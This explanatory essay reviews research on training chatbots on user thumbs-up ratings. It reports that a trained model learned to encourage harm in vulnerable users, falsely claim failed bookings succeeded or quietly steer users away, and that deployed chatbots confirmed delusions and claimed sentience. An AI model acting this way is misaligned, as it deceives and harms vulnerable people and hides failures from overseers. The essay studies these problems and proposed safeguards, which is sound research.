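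*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when harmful behaviour can win some users' approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards replies rated thumbs up and away from those rated thumbs down.

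| Situation | Why harmful replies earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat is tempted by something harmful, such as drug use | The user wanted encouragement | To encourage it |
| A user wants a booking, but the booking tool fails | The user couldn't see the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Users who went ahead enjoyed it at first and gave better ratings | To leave out the risks |
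| A user asks a political question | The user liked agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers then made the therapy chats more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were open to manipulation, the model learned to recognize them from their character descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

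Training on user approval can teach a model to harm vulnerable users even when they are few. Suppose good advice gets a thumbs up from 80 per cent of ordinary users and 30 per cent of vulnerable ones, while harmful encouragement gets one from 10 per cent and 90 per cent. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, a model that always gives good advice earns approval 79.0 per cent of the time, and one that always encourages harm earns it 11.6 per cent of the time. A model that gives ordinary users good advice and vulnerable users harmful encouragement earns it 80.2 per cent of the time. This mixed strategy earns more approval than always giving good advice, however small the vulnerable group is, as long as the model can identify its members and training is sensitive enough to pick up the difference.

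Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety data to the training, up to three-quarters of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about its success and learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to notice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and the model that targeted 2 per cent of users scored no differently on them than it had before training.

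Every user in the experiment was simulated, and the researchers had written the vulnerable ones to reward harm. The results don't show how many real people would do so, or how strongly, but they do show that training can find a weakness in a small group without anyone pointing it out. Paid raters are a harder target because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it, while a chatbot that remembers its users has a lot of information about them.

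### What real conversations look like

Anthropic has since looked for similar patterns in actual use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for exchanges that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values.

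Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot might seriously distort someone's view of reality, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one conversation in 300 showed a user in a severely vulnerable state, such as an acute crisis. At these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that might seriously distort a user's view of reality and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user. The milder cases clustered in personal subjects, with about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle having at least moderate potential for harm, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development.

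Often a user brought a suspicion, the chatbot confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation. The chatbot seldom caused the problem by inventing claims outright. In some conversations, it endorsed elaborate stories of surveillance and persecution over dozens of messages.

The ratings bear most directly on the safe-user assumption. In a separate collection of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it. But ratings were well below average where users had sent a message the chatbot wrote for them and then regretted it. People marked the chatbot down for harm they had noticed. Users who have come to believe something false haven't noticed the harm, so their approval is least informative in the cases where detecting it matters most.

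Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On prompts designed to invite this kind of harm, using the model to select replies didn't make harmful ones much more or less common. This is a better result than raw approval would suggest, but it means the model offered little protection. The study is observational and doesn't show that training on feedback caused the conversations it found.

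*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied severe cases in much more detail, using 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21 per cent the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to run much longer after either side expressed affection. About a third of the time, a user who admitted to thinking about violence got encouragement from the chatbot.

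These 19 people came forward because something had gone wrong, so we can't use the figures to estimate how common such experiences are. Moore and colleagues also can't separate what the chatbots caused from problems the users already had. That distinction matters less for an alignment proposal than for a doctor, because in either case the person supplying the feedback was in no condition to supervise the system.

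### Should researchers solve the easier problem first?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, recommends relaxing a hard problem before attacking it, by removing constraints until you have something to work on but the problem is still a little confusing. Beginners often try to satisfy every constraint at once, find that no idea meets them all, and give up.

His example comes from his own work in 2018, when he was trying to penalize an AI for side effects, such as breaking a vase while cleaning, and had convinced himself that no clean solution existed. He then asked what he would do if he had a complete mathematical description of human preferences. Under that assumption, it seemed obvious that harm is a loss of people's ability to get what they want. Nobody has such a description, so he dropped the assumption and penalized the AI for changing its own ability to achieve a range of goals, whatever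 people's true preferences might be. The resulting method still has loopholes, but he might never have found it if he had insisted on realistic assumptions throughout.

Defenders of incremental research point to the longer history behind ChatGPT. It was a refinement of GPT-3, which was a larger version of GPT-2, which built on earlier neural networks for language. Few people doing the early work could have predicted where it would lead. If the hardest parts of alignment need ideas that nobody can develop yet, researchers have to start with the parts they can work on now.

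ChatGPT's history is weaker support than Turner's story because it lists the steps that turned out to matter and leaves out the dead ends. The builders of language models also had no deadline, whereas alignment researchers would run out of time if dangerous systems arrived before their work was complete.

Turner added the condition that a simplification must not assume away all of the difficulty. Critics can argue that the safe-user assumption does this for part of the problem. Turner's idealized preferences were a temporary simplification, and he could see how to remove them. But if a method defines success only as the user's approval, its goal depends on the user being reliable, and it isn't clear what would be left without that assumption. By Hanks's standard, someone still has to argue that the lesson holds once the simplifying assumption is removed.

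Christiano agreed with Wei Dai that some inputs make people behave badly and that judging well is much harder than manipulating values. He thought their disagreement was mild and a matter of degree, over which problem was more important and easier to make progress on. He had years of experience with one approach to making AIs try to help their users, so he thought he would contribute most by continuing with it. That is a sensible reason for one researcher, but if everyone reasons this way, nobody will work on the problem of unsafe users.

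Other researchers suggested leaving the problem to the future, when better AI could help solve it. Wei Dai replied that they should at least acknowledge that the problem exists and somebody will have to solve it. The suggestion also depends on people's judgement staying sound until then, and chatbots already flatter hundreds of millions of users.

### Designs that expect unreliable people

In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) start from the idea that a conversation can go wrong over several steps, and they borrow their mathematics from work on aircraft and self-driving cars. When a car is speeding towards a traffic jam, it may already be too late to brake, even though the car hasn't hit anything yet. In their chatbot example, a child whose parents are out asks for help with cooking. The advice "Take a bowl" is harmless in itself, but becomes dangerous if the child puts a metal bowl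 in the microwave.

They define safety as never violating a person's critical needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin. The AI keeps an internal picture, z, of the situation. A function ℓ(z) measures how far the situation is from failure, and is negative once failure has happened. The value of starting from z is

V(z) = max over AI strategies of [ min over allowed human behaviour of ( lowest ℓ reached at any time ) ]

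If V is zero or more, the AI has some way to prevent failure even if the person does the worst thing the designers allowed for. A safety filter uses this calculation while the AI works. Its monitor checks whether a backup strategy could still keep the person safe after the AI's next action. If not, the filter replaces the action, for instance by changing "a bowl" to "a microwave-safe bowl".

This model does not require the user to be safe. Unlike the assistance game, it includes the person's beliefs and intentions and lets the AI's words change them. Designers can allow for every possible human action, only reasonable ones, or all except those in which people knowingly harm themselves. Allowing for every possible action tends to make the system too cautious to be useful.

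Bajcsy and Fisac prove that the filter works if its monitor is accurate and the person stays within the allowed behaviour. The proof covers only failures that the AI can recognize, and they acknowledge that a chatbot may not detect psychological harm. When they wrote, engineers had built such filters only for physical machines, where a few positions and speeds describe the situation. Researchers have no agreed measure of safety for a conversation about a failing marriage that is comparable to a car's distance from the one in front.

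Assisted oversight, as in recursive reward modelling, addresses a different weakness by using an assistant that can show users what they would have missed, such as the error message behind a supposedly successful booking. This should help whenever the user would have objected if they had known. It helps less when the user sees everything but has come to want the wrong thing. The assistants also learned from people's feedback, so they may share the faults they are supposed to catch. Leike and colleagues left open whether small errors would grow or die out as each agent helped to train the next.

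Dragan, who described the hacked restaurant booking, recommends that a system stay uncertain about what people want instead of settling on one best guess. Such a system wouldn't conclude that users want a lot of persuasion because they welcomed a little. But Dragan warns that this doesn't correct for feedback that is consistently wrong, because the system becomes confident in the wrong answer.

Wei Dai's own, more radical suggestion was that an AI might take its final goal from the considered conclusions of idealized people, such as simulated human minds living in a safe and familiar environment. It would learn from real people only to estimate what the idealized people would conclude. If the real people's values became corrupted, the AI could eventually stop relying on those people. Nobody can build such simulations. One critic also preferred to trust people facing a situation over idealized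 people reasoning about it from a distance.

### Varying the user

Roboticists who don't know how slippery a floor is train their robot on many different floors. Leike and colleagues similarly suggested training the reward model on a wider range of situations, which might help it cope with new ones, but they didn't suggest varying the user.

A developer could train one system on simulated users who are unreliable in different ways. Some would miss what the AI did, some would be confident and wrong, some would enjoy flattery, and some would be in a crisis. The developer would choose a range for each trait and simulate users across all the ranges. Williams and colleagues in effect ran a small version of this experiment when they mixed vulnerable users with less vulnerable ones. The mix made their model better at telling users apart, but it didn't make the model cautious with everyone.

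OpenAI's robot hand had also learned to work out what kind of cube it was holding, and this made it more skilful. Dropping a cube counts as failure whatever the cube is like. But if the reward is the user's approval, changing the user also changes what counts as success, and the best strategy is to give each person whatever they will approve of. Varying the user can therefore produce caution only if the developer scores the result independently of the user's approval at that moment. The developer could check a booking against the airline's records, and doctors can write a medical scenario and its answer in advance. Regret expressed weeks later might help to score a message to an estranged brother, but it wouldn't help to detect a false belief that the user still holds.

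A user may also become more dependent or more suspicious after a month of conversations with the AI, whereas a floor is just as slippery after a robot crosses it. The simulation would have to include these changes, but language models playing users are too clear and cooperative even in a single phone call or shopping request. *DelusionEval* (2026) argues for tests based on realistic, long conversations with vulnerable people, because ordinary collections of chat logs don't cover such conversations.

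Robotics researchers finish by running the controller on a real robot to see whether it falls. Williams and colleagues explained that repeatedly deploying their models to real users would have been very costly and might have raised ethical problems. Researchers can't knowingly expose people in distress to a manipulative chatbot to find out whether their simulated users were accurate. They can compare the simulation with records of past harm, such as the 19 sets of messages that Moore's team collected, but those records show how people responded to earlier chatbots, not to the one being tested.
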